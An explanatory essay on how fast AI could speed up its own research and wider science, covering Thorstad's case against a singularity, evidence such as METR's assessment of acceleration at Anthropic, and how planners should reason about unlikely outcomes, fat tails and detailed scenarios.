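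Over very long periods, economic growth has sped up. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history more people produced more ideas, and better technology then fed more people. This resembles the research feedback loop, with population growth in place of growth in computing. Robin Hanson, another economist, described history as a few long stretches of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and then industry, each much faster than the last. David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of world output over thousands of years. If output continued to follow that curve, it would become infinite around the middle of this century.

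More recent growth, however, has been steady. The economist Charles Jones points out that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without lifting the rate for long. Jones's explanation is that ideas became harder to find, and growth stayed steady only because countries kept adding researchers. AI might likewise keep growth at 2% when it would otherwise slow.

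Those who expect an acceleration reply that Kremer's loop broke because people had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. AI could repair the loop, because a company can turn revenue into chips and run artificial researchers on them. A commenter made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, and added that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad called that claim deeply misleading. In his view, history contains moves from slower to faster rates of growth, which are different from a rate that keeps rising.

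The history gives only weak support to either side. Hanson's three stretches contain just two transitions, far too few to estimate when another might come. Roodman's curve fits the distant past better than the last few decades. Thorstad also cites a well-known 1960 model that fitted the growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. But 150 steady years do not rule out a change either, since no technology of that period could do research by itself.

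### Thorstad's case against a singularity

Thorstad argues against the "singularity hypothesis", which holds that self-improving AI will gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. This is a stronger claim than that AI will speed up research. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI might reach human level, and objects only to the claim that it would then go on to far exceed it.

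He puts the burden of proof on those who predict sustained growth of this kind. Such growth would be extraordinary, he argues, so they need extraordinary evidence, and people should consider it improbable until they supply it. One forum commenter asked what evidence, short of the event itself, could satisfy him. The challenge is fair, but a reasonable answer would be several years of measured doubling times that keep getting shorter, with some reason to expect the trend to continue.

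Next, Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. However, the simple model already includes this effect. With r at 1.5, each doubling needs about 1.6 times as much research as the last, and progress still accelerates because the research arrives twice as fast.

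The chip figures can also support the other side. Chips doubled in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose about eighteen-fold. Cunningham and colleagues' formula would give an r of about 5 for that period. Chip research did not explode, because people were doing it and better chips did not produce more researchers. Thorstad replied to the general point in the forum discussion that he never considered diminishing returns decisive, only one reason for doubt that a good enough argument could outweigh.

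He then turns to bottlenecks. If a programmer can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, the whole can run at most ten times faster. Forum commenters replied that the inputs to AI research can often replace one another. For example, a company short of data can use more computing power to generate some. They may be right about data, but it is harder to see what could replace a factory that takes years to build.

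Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the factories that make them cost billions. Such limits will surely stop growth eventually, but they mostly apply to hardware, and nobody knows how much better software could become on existing chips.

His remaining reason for doubt is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. This pattern partly depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are built so that each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Cunningham and colleagues instead measure how much extra research a better system makes possible,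 so their result does not depend on which scale of intelligence they choose.

Thorstad finds that the best-known arguments for a singularity don't overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person, helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern will last. Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort kept computers doubling in power, but the effort rose enormously.

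These are good reasons to doubt growth across many orders of magnitude. They matter less to most planners, because a far smaller change, such as a decade at ten times the baseline pace, can still catch them unprepared. Thorstad explicitly sets aside weaker economic claims of this kind.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added more people, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

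return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores, and estimate the response of capabilities to better algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining number must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

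One estimate of how close companies are comes from comparing two Claude models that are 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which would give the loop roughly 60% of the strength it needs.

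Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation with those numbers gives a loop that would have to become about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. The sceptical technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates five to ten times. Much of the gap between the economists and Naam may therefore come from how much one trusts engineers' reports about their own work.

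Trials with programmers give good reason for caution about whether AI could speed up progress. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later found that some of the same programmers were probably working about 18% faster with newer tools, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true effect could have been zero. The later results may also understate the gain, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the trial.

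Tests of AI working alone have had mixed results. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest and picks the low-hanging fruit. One test used a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contestants had already made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took the contestants about 16 hours of work. The Decoder reported that six AI models, with up to $10,000 to spend, added little to that speedup.

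All these calculations rely on past data, and the loop appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two members of Cunningham's team wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their estimates were "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What METR found at Anthropic

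The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. That is about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

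METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

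The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR also warned that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. Staff claimed in informal polls to be about twelve times as productive with AI, but METR gave this very little weight.

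Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said the details could help competitors go faster, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

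The report weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's reasons for doubt in September, including that there was no sign yet of faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that this was a defensible conclusion from the public models, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased ones. Naam's other reasons still stand, namely that AI automates only short pieces of research and that each new gain is harder to achieve than the last. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that judgment.

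Even a true doubling of the pace of progress would not show that the loop can sustain itself. Let x be the strength of the loop, where 1 is the level at which it sustains itself. In a simple version of the model, if people and chips keep increasing at their old rates, a loop with x below 1 eventually multiplies the growth rate by 1 ÷ (1 − x). Progress runs twice as fast when x is 0.5 and five times as fast when x is 0.8. In both cases, it would slow down again if companies stopped adding people and chips. A planner could therefore see a large speed-up without any explosion, and a small increase in x matters more the closer x is to 1.

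Forecasters had considered a somewhat larger speed-up unlikely. In August 2025, METR published a study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in "effective compute", which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave it 8%. A doubling at one company on a different measure does not prove them wrong, but it happened three years before 2029.

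### Faster AI research, science and economic change

AI research could accelerate even if little else does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind. AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much more slowly at managing a hospital ward.

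Science lies somewhere in between. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with three for research that AI can do and seven for factories, clinical trials and approval. If AI does its part ten times faster, the total falls to 7.3 years, an overall speed-up of less than 1.4 times. The speed-up could be larger if AI also found ways to run shorter trials, but regulators would have to accept them, and patients' bodies would still take time to respond. A proof in pure mathematics has almost none of these delays.

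AI has barely changed the wider economy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks AI already deserves to be called AGI, but he still finds the world much the same.

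Slow change in the economy can also hold back AI research, because companies need revenue, electricity and permission to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If compute is the bottleneck, town council decisions will also affect the speed-up factor.

A planner needs to estimate separately how much AI could speed up AI research, the science she cares about, and the institutions that have to use the results. An office that defends government computers against AI-assisted hackers may have to plan around the pace of AI research. A health ministry could accept the same estimate of that pace and still expect most new medicines to arrive only a few years sooner.

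## How can outcomes that each look unlikely become likely?

A planner who ignores every outcome with a probability under 10% can still see one of them happen. She may have ignored many such outcomes, her plan may cover a long period, she may have misjudged the pace of progress, or new evidence may raise a probability that she was right to put low at the time. People who want fringe AI futures taken seriously often conflate these four reasons, although each requires a different calculation and has different limits. The possibility of acceleration matters mainly through the third reason, the pace of progress, and it raises probabilities by less than many people expect. In the main example below, a 20% chance that progress runs ten times faster raises an event's probability from about 10% to about 20%.

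### Many unlikely outcomes

Suppose a city government lists 20 surprises that AI might bring by 2036 and gives each a probability of 5%. If the surprises are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that none occurs is 0.95^20, or 36%. The chance of at least one is therefore 64%, even though the city wouldn't plan for any of them individually.

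The chance that at least one of several unlikely events happens depends on how the events are connected. If a city is certain to award a contract to exactly one of 20 companies with equal chances, each company has a 5% chance of winning, and the chance that one of them wins is 100%. If 20 services all rely on one AI supplier with a 5% chance of failing, they fail together or not at all, so the chance of at least one failure is only 5%. The average number of events is one in both cases, as it would be for 20 independent events with a 5% chance each.

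Surprises from AI are probably partly correlated, because faster progress would make many of them more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fast world in which each of 20 surprises has a 41% probability, and that otherwise each has a 1% probability. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 26%, down from 64% if they were independent. About eight would happen in the fast world and usually none in the slow world, so a budget for one surprise would suit neither world.

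A reader can be nearly certain that AI will be disruptive and still find each particular disruptive outcome improbable. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tells policymakers that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely, then offers five scenarios with two endings each. In one ending of the slowest scenario, progress levels off and people get cheap, useful tools. In the other, criminals use freely available models to launch a wave of automated hacking. If the ten endings are mutually exclusive, their probabilities must average less than 10%, because together they can't cover every possibility. Expecting something strange to happen is a reason to keep some money and staff in reserve, but not a reason to commit them to one particular strange outcome.

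### Longer periods

Builders in earthquake zones often plan for the "hundred-year earthquake". Nordhaus (2010) uses this example in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* to discuss how remote an event has to be before planners can ignore it. An earthquake with a constant 1% chance each year has a 4.9% chance of striking during a five-year plan, but a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of striking within a century. Twenty planners in a row could each have the same good reason to leave it out of their five-year plan, and it would probably strike during at least one of those plans.

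Some unlikely events remain unlikely even over long periods. Experts put the annual chance of a very large asteroid impact at about one in a billion, or roughly one in ten million over a century.

The calculation also assumes that the planner knows the annual chance. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 2% or zero. Her average is 1%, but the chance over a century is only 43%, because in half the cases the event can never happen. She should also lower her estimate as years pass without the event. After 50 such years, she should think there is only about a 27% probability that the annual chance is 2%.

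### Doubt about the pace

Now take an event that depends on research, such as a cure for some disease, with an average wait of 100 years at the baseline pace. Assume for the moment that it has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance in any short stretch of time stays the same however long people have already waited. If W is the average wait at the baseline pace and s is the speed-up factor, the chance that the event happens within T calendar years is

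1 − e^(−sT/W)

With T at 10 and W at 100, the chance is 9.5% at the baseline pace. At ten times that pace, the decade contains a century's worth of progress and the chance is 63%.

A planner who isn't sure which pace will hold can average the two. Say she puts a weight of 20% on the tenfold speed-up and 80% on the baseline. (Where such a weight could come from is a separate matter.) The mixture is

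0.2 × 63% + 0.8 × 9.5% = 20%

The event is still unlikely, but it is no longer a remote possibility. More than three-fifths of its probability comes from the fast scenario, so a planner who drops that scenario as too unlikely also ignores most of the event's probability. This is the best argument for including an unlikely acceleration in a set of scenarios.

The same weights have very different effects on other events:

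| Average wait at baseline pace | Ten-year chance at baseline pace | Ten-year chance at tenfold pace | Mixture with 20% on tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28% | 96% | 42% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 63% | 20% |
| 300 years | 3.3% | 28% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 years | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

An event with an average wait of 1,000 years is nearly three times as likely as it first looked, but at 2.7% it is still unlikely.

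The probability also depends on the size and timing of the speed-up. If it began halfway through the decade, the probability of the 100-year event would drop from 20% to 16%. A doubling of the pace, which is roughly what METR found for AI progress at Anthropic, would raise the probability far less than a tenfold increase. If a planner gives a doubling a 20% chance, the probability of the event is 11%, and it rises to 18% if the doubling is certain.

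### New evidence

The planner can do all the arithmetic for the first three routes today, but new evidence can change the weights themselves. Two strong, independent observations can be enough to make a fringe scenario the leading one. Suppose she gives a scenario a probability of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. If she then observes something that is ten times as likely under this scenario as under its rival, her odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises them to 100 to 19, or about 84%.

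Independent evidence is hard to find. Two newspaper reports of one laboratory test count as a single observation, and two studies of the same company's internal data count as roughly one. How strongly an observation supports a scenario also depends on the rival scenario. METR's finding at Anthropic strongly supports "some speed-up" but supports "ten times the baseline pace" much more weakly, because a one-time doubling would explain it just as well.

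The planner also cannot count on future evidence to prove the scenario right. Suppose the observation has a 50% chance of appearing under the 5% scenario and a 5% chance under its rival. She will see it about 7% of the time. The other 93% of the time, she should lower her probability from 5% to 2.7%. Her expected probability after looking is still 5%. Anyone who feels sure that next year's evidence will prove a scenario right should raise its probability now.

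### How far acceleration can raise a probability

Doubt about the pace of progress can raise an event's chance by only a limited amount. Let b be the event's chance at the baseline pace and w the total weight on acceleration. Even if acceleration made the event certain, its overall chance would be (1 − w) × b + w, which can't exceed b + w. For the event with a 100-year wait, a 20% weight on acceleration gives an overall chance of at most 28%.

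To make that event more likely than not, the planner would need to give acceleration a probability of at least 45% if acceleration made the event certain, or about 75% if it meant a tenfold speed-up. The mere possibility of acceleration is therefore not enough to conclude that a particular development a century away will probably arrive within ten years. That conclusion requires believing that acceleration is quite likely, or that the development was less than a century away to begin with.

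The maximum increase is smaller for very rare events. When an event is improbable even at the faster pace, a tenfold speed-up makes it about ten times as likely, so the mixture multiplies its baseline chance by at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8. The last two rows of the table are close to that limit.

Evidence can lift the chance of the event above these ceilings by raising w. A planner who starts by giving the tenfold speed-up a weight of 5% puts the event's chance at 12%. If one strong observation raises that weight to 34% and another raises it to 84%, the event's chance rises to 28% and then 55%.

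Progress could also turn out slower than the baseline. *How AI could slow scientific progress* challenges the common-sense view that AI will greatly speed up science as it enters every stage of research. If the planner moves 10 percentage points of weight from the baseline to a world where research runs at half speed, the mixture falls only slightly, from 20.3% to 19.8%. The effect is small because a slowdown can remove only part of the baseline's 9.5% chance, whereas an acceleration can add up to 90.5 percentage points.

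### Events that do not speed up with research

So far the calculation has assumed that all the steps an event depends on speed up together. That is false for a new constitution, which depends on a parliament and perhaps a referendum. A tunnel that takes 15 years to dig cannot open within ten, even if an AI system designs it in an afternoon.

Most events that interest planners require several steps in sequence. An event might need research that takes 70 years on average, followed by construction and public consent that take 30, so the total average wait is still 100 years. If the research runs ten times faster but the second stage keeps its pace, the chance that both finish within the decade rises from 2% to 14%. With a 20% weight on acceleration, the overall chance is 4.4%, compared with 20% in the earlier calculation, which treated the wait as a single stage and sped up all of it.

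Some of the difference arises because two stages rarely both finish early, but most of it arises because AI shortens only one of them. If both stages ran ten times faster, the chance in the fast scenario would be 61%, close to the original 63%.

The planner should therefore ask what the event depends on before she applies a speed-up factor to it. Faster research could also make some events less likely, for example by producing a vaccine before an epidemic starts.

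### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a tenfold acceleration in technological progress is more than a remote possibility. Once AI can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do, they expect a century of progress in under ten years, unless countries agree to slow down. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. In that timeline, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human deliberation would not speed up, so for decision-makers it would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

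Their argument rests on how fast research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power available to run AI systems rises 2.5-fold and each unit of computing power does about ten times as much work. AI's growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total grows at nearly AI's rate.

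A century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, according to their model. The model allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers getting in one another's way. They round the figure up to 1,000, then multiply it by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't set off a feedback loop in its own development. Effort still grows ten-million-fold, a thousand times more than they need. (A later passage gives ten billion for what seems to be the same scenario, but the lower figure is ample.)

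The margin is so large that many of these estimates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. The extra factor of ten for experiments is weaker, because MacAskill and Moorhouse assume it rather than derive it from data. They answer the common objection that experiments are slow by arguing that AI systems could design much better ones, reuse old data and run simulations, and that investors would invest heavily in laboratories and robots. All of this would help, but it wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

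They also point out that overall progress is an average, so the slowest field can't hold it back. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields might together supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics didn't advance at all. This is a fair defence of the headline claim, but it makes the claim less useful to planners in the slow fields, such as those at a health ministry.

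The claim is also conditional on AI first matching human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades. Their accelerated decade starts at that point, so a planner with a horizon of 2036 can't use their "more likely than not" as her weight on acceleration. Suppose she gives AI a 40% chance of matching researchers by 2031, and a 60% chance of a tenfold speed-up if it does. Her weight on acceleration is then 24%, and it covers only the second half of her decade. The event with the 100-year wait would have a 17% chance of happening by 2036.

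In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gives a 50% chance that, within ten years of that point, AI could advance technology by a century in a single year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. If the two estimates are independent, there is a 25% chance that both come true on schedule, by 2044. Alexander raises a good objection to such rapid progress. New technology usually grows out of many people tinkering with the last generation of it. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, nobody can get through a hundred of them in a year, however clever they are. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking.

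MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that AI progress could slow and that AI may matter only about as much as personal computers or the internet. They want governments to prepare anyway, because much of the preparation would cost little if the acceleration never came. That argument also works for people who think the acceleration is much less likely than they do.

### When the argument for a low number is wrong

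A probability may also look low because somebody has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

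Suppose the reported probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

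One in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many other flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even with lives at stake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

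Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculation is correct. Suppose a planner applies this to her argument that AI progress will stay near the baseline pace. She is 95% confident in the theory that research needs physical experiments, 80% confident in her model of how much they would slow AI down, and 99% confident in her arithmetic. Her argument then has about a 75% chance of holding. If she would give some event a 1% chance if the argument holds and a 10% chance if it fails, her overall figure should be about 3.2%.

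This is the same mixture as earlier, with "the argument fails" in place of "progress accelerates", so the same upper limit applies. A 25% chance that the argument is wrong can add at most 25 percentage points to the event's probability, and it adds that much only if the event is certain when the argument fails.

Doubt about an argument can move a mid-range probability estimate up or down, but it pushes an estimate close to zero up, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues note that doubt pulls estimates near 100% down in the same way. Someone who is 99% sure of an intelligence explosion should make the same allowance for error as someone who is 99% sure there won't be one. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions would make both of them less vulnerable to a single mistake.

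### Being likely and dominating an average

A very improbable outcome can determine an average. After 50 years, an economy that grows by 2% a year is 2.7 times as large, and one that grows by 30% a year is about 500,000 times as large. If a planner gives the first a 99% probability and the second 1%, the average is about 5,000 times today's output. The fast scenario accounts for more than 99.9% of that average despite its 1% probability. Nobody should expect to see the average itself, because it is far from both outcomes. The median outcome is an economy 2.7 times as large as today's.

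The fast scenario's importance to a decision depends on what the planner averages. If she cares about total output, the fast scenario dominates the average. If she thinks each doubling of income improves people's lives by about the same amount, she should average doublings. The slow economy doubles 1.4 times in 50 years and the fast one 19 times. Measured in doublings, the fast scenario supplies only about 12% of the expected gain.

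The economist Martin Weitzman found the same kind of dominance in the interest rates that governments use to compare present and future money. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he imagined people a century later finding even the most optimistic growth forecasts of his day too modest. He could equally imagine a crowded, polluted and disappointing future. Each future implies a different interest rate, and nobody knows which will occur.

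Weitzman showed that a planner who is unsure of the discount rate should average the discount factors (the present value of one future dollar under each rate), not the rates themselves. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 7%, with equal probability, and a project pays $1 million in 200 years. At the average rate of 4%, that payment is worth about $390 today. It is worth about $137,000 if the rate is 1% and little more than a dollar if it is 7%, so the average present value is about $68,000. Almost all of that value comes from the 1% scenario, although its probability remains 50%.

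The same arithmetic applies to waiting times, because the chance that an event has still not happened shrinks over the years just as the value of a future dollar does. So the planner who was torn between annual chances of 2% and zero should think the event less likely after each decade without it, since the cases in which it still hasn't happened are mostly those with the lower chance.

If she instead averaged what a dollar invested today would be worth in 200 years, the 7% scenario would dominate, just as the 30% economy does. This reversal puzzled economists for years. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?*, concluded that the conflict disappears once people plan their consumption optimally, and that the long-run rate falls towards its lowest possible value. In scenario planning, a claim that some future "dominates"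 means little unless the planner says which quantity she averaged.

### Fat tails

The chance of an extreme outcome is also easy to underestimate when there are few past cases. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve and a planner knows its spread, or standard deviation. The chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the true figure may be larger than her estimate, so the chance of a value more than five estimated standard deviations above the average rises to about one in 3,700. With two observations, it is about one in 53. Planners who compare transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions have two observations, which are too few for the formula to be very reliable.

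A distribution whose extreme values keep this much probability has "fat tails". Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance about the spread gives most potential catastrophes fat tails, since disasters are too rare to learn their probabilities from experience. As an illustration, he estimated that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these figures unbelievably crude. Weitzman thought the vagueness made the danger more serious, while other economists tended to dismiss such numbers as too speculative.

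He then showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from such a catastrophe has no upper limit, a result that became known as the Dismal Theorem. The catastrophe therefore outweighs everything else in the calculation, even though it remains improbable.

Nordhaus replied that fat tails alone are not enough to produce this result. In his simplified version, α measures how strongly people dislike risk, and k measures how quickly the probability falls as consumption approaches zero, so a lower k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite whenever k + 2 is greater than α. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but not when k is 1 and α is 3.5. The theorem therefore needs a very fat tail, a very strong dislike of risk, or some of both. It also implies that the world should be willing to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however small the chance of a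 collision, which Nordhaus considers unrealistic.

Nordhaus suggests a practical test, which he illustrates with building codes. A city that plans for the hundred-year earthquake might ban houses within 100 metres of a fault. Its planners can repeat the analysis for the thousand-year earthquake, then the ten-thousand-year one. If the safe distance levels off, the rare events matter but the city can still choose a sensible rule. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, there is no best rule. Nordhaus saw no convincing evidence that climate change was a problem without a best rule. A planner could apply the same test to AI by adding faster and faster scenarios and checking whether her decision still changes.

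The decision may also stop changing simply because nothing she can do would affect the most extreme outcomes. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that no available policy could stop. It might dominate the expected loss, but it should not influence the choice between policies. Similarly, the possibility of 30% annual growth may account for nearly all of a finance ministry's average forecast, but it should affect this year's budget only if some budget item would turn out better or worse in that economy.

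## How far can a detailed scenario be trusted?

A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong as a whole, because each added detail can only lower its probability. If a story makes 20 claims, and each has a 90% chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Readers often find a story more believable when it has more detail, because well-chosen details make it easier to picture.

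The main event of an unlikely story can still be likely. AI could come to automate most AI research by 2030 in many ways, and a scenario describes only one of them. A planner therefore has to judge the event separately from the story. She may overestimate the event's probability because the story is vivid, or underestimate it because she has seen a long list of things that must happen first.

### Why details persuade

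In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people follow the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda's description fits a feminist much better than it fits a bank teller.

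The error was hard to remove. When the first option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated it less likely than the second. When people were asked which option they would bet $10 on, 56% still chose the second. The error rate fell to 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Physicians made the same error in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 of them short case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

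Scenarios usually add causes, which also make an outcome seem more likely. In April 1982, one group of students estimated the chance of a flood in North America in 1983 drowning more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

Professional forecasters made the same kind of error at a congress in Istanbul that July. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. The other group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year at 0.47%.

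The forecasters' answers are partly defensible, because each forecaster saw only one version and so nobody contradicted herself. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a route that the other had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low and the scenario was useful. A planner who reads a persuasive story can check her own estimates by judging how likely the outcome is by any route, then making sure that her figure for the story is lower.

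Psychologists have also disagreed about what the experiments prove. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such "biases are not biases", and Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that people make large errors about frequencies too. In one of their 1983 surveys, 65% of students estimated that the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack was higher than the percentage who had had one at any age. But the error becomes much rarer when people estimate numbers of cases instead of percentages. A planner can use this by imagining 1,000 possible futures and asking how many contain a break in relations, then how many of those also contain an invasion.

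*Burdensome Details*, an essay that applies the experiments to futurists' long accounts of the future, warns that people who avoid the error in a side-by-side comparison may still make it elsewhere. Readers of such an account almost never see a short version to compare it with.

### Imagining more futures

Splitting an event into parts can also raise its apparent probability, even when the parts add nothing new. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

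s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Suppose "AI causes a serious crisis by 2036" has a strength of 2 and "no serious crisis" has 8. The judged probability is 20%. Now somebody rewrites the first hypothesis as "AI causes a power failure, an epidemic or any other serious crisis". If each of the three parts has a strength of 1, the total is 3 and the judged probability rises to 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. Splitting "no serious crisis" into its varieties would lower it in the same way.

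People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than from "natural causes". One explanation is that they take the longer wording as a hint from the researcher. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to see a hint in their own phone number, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

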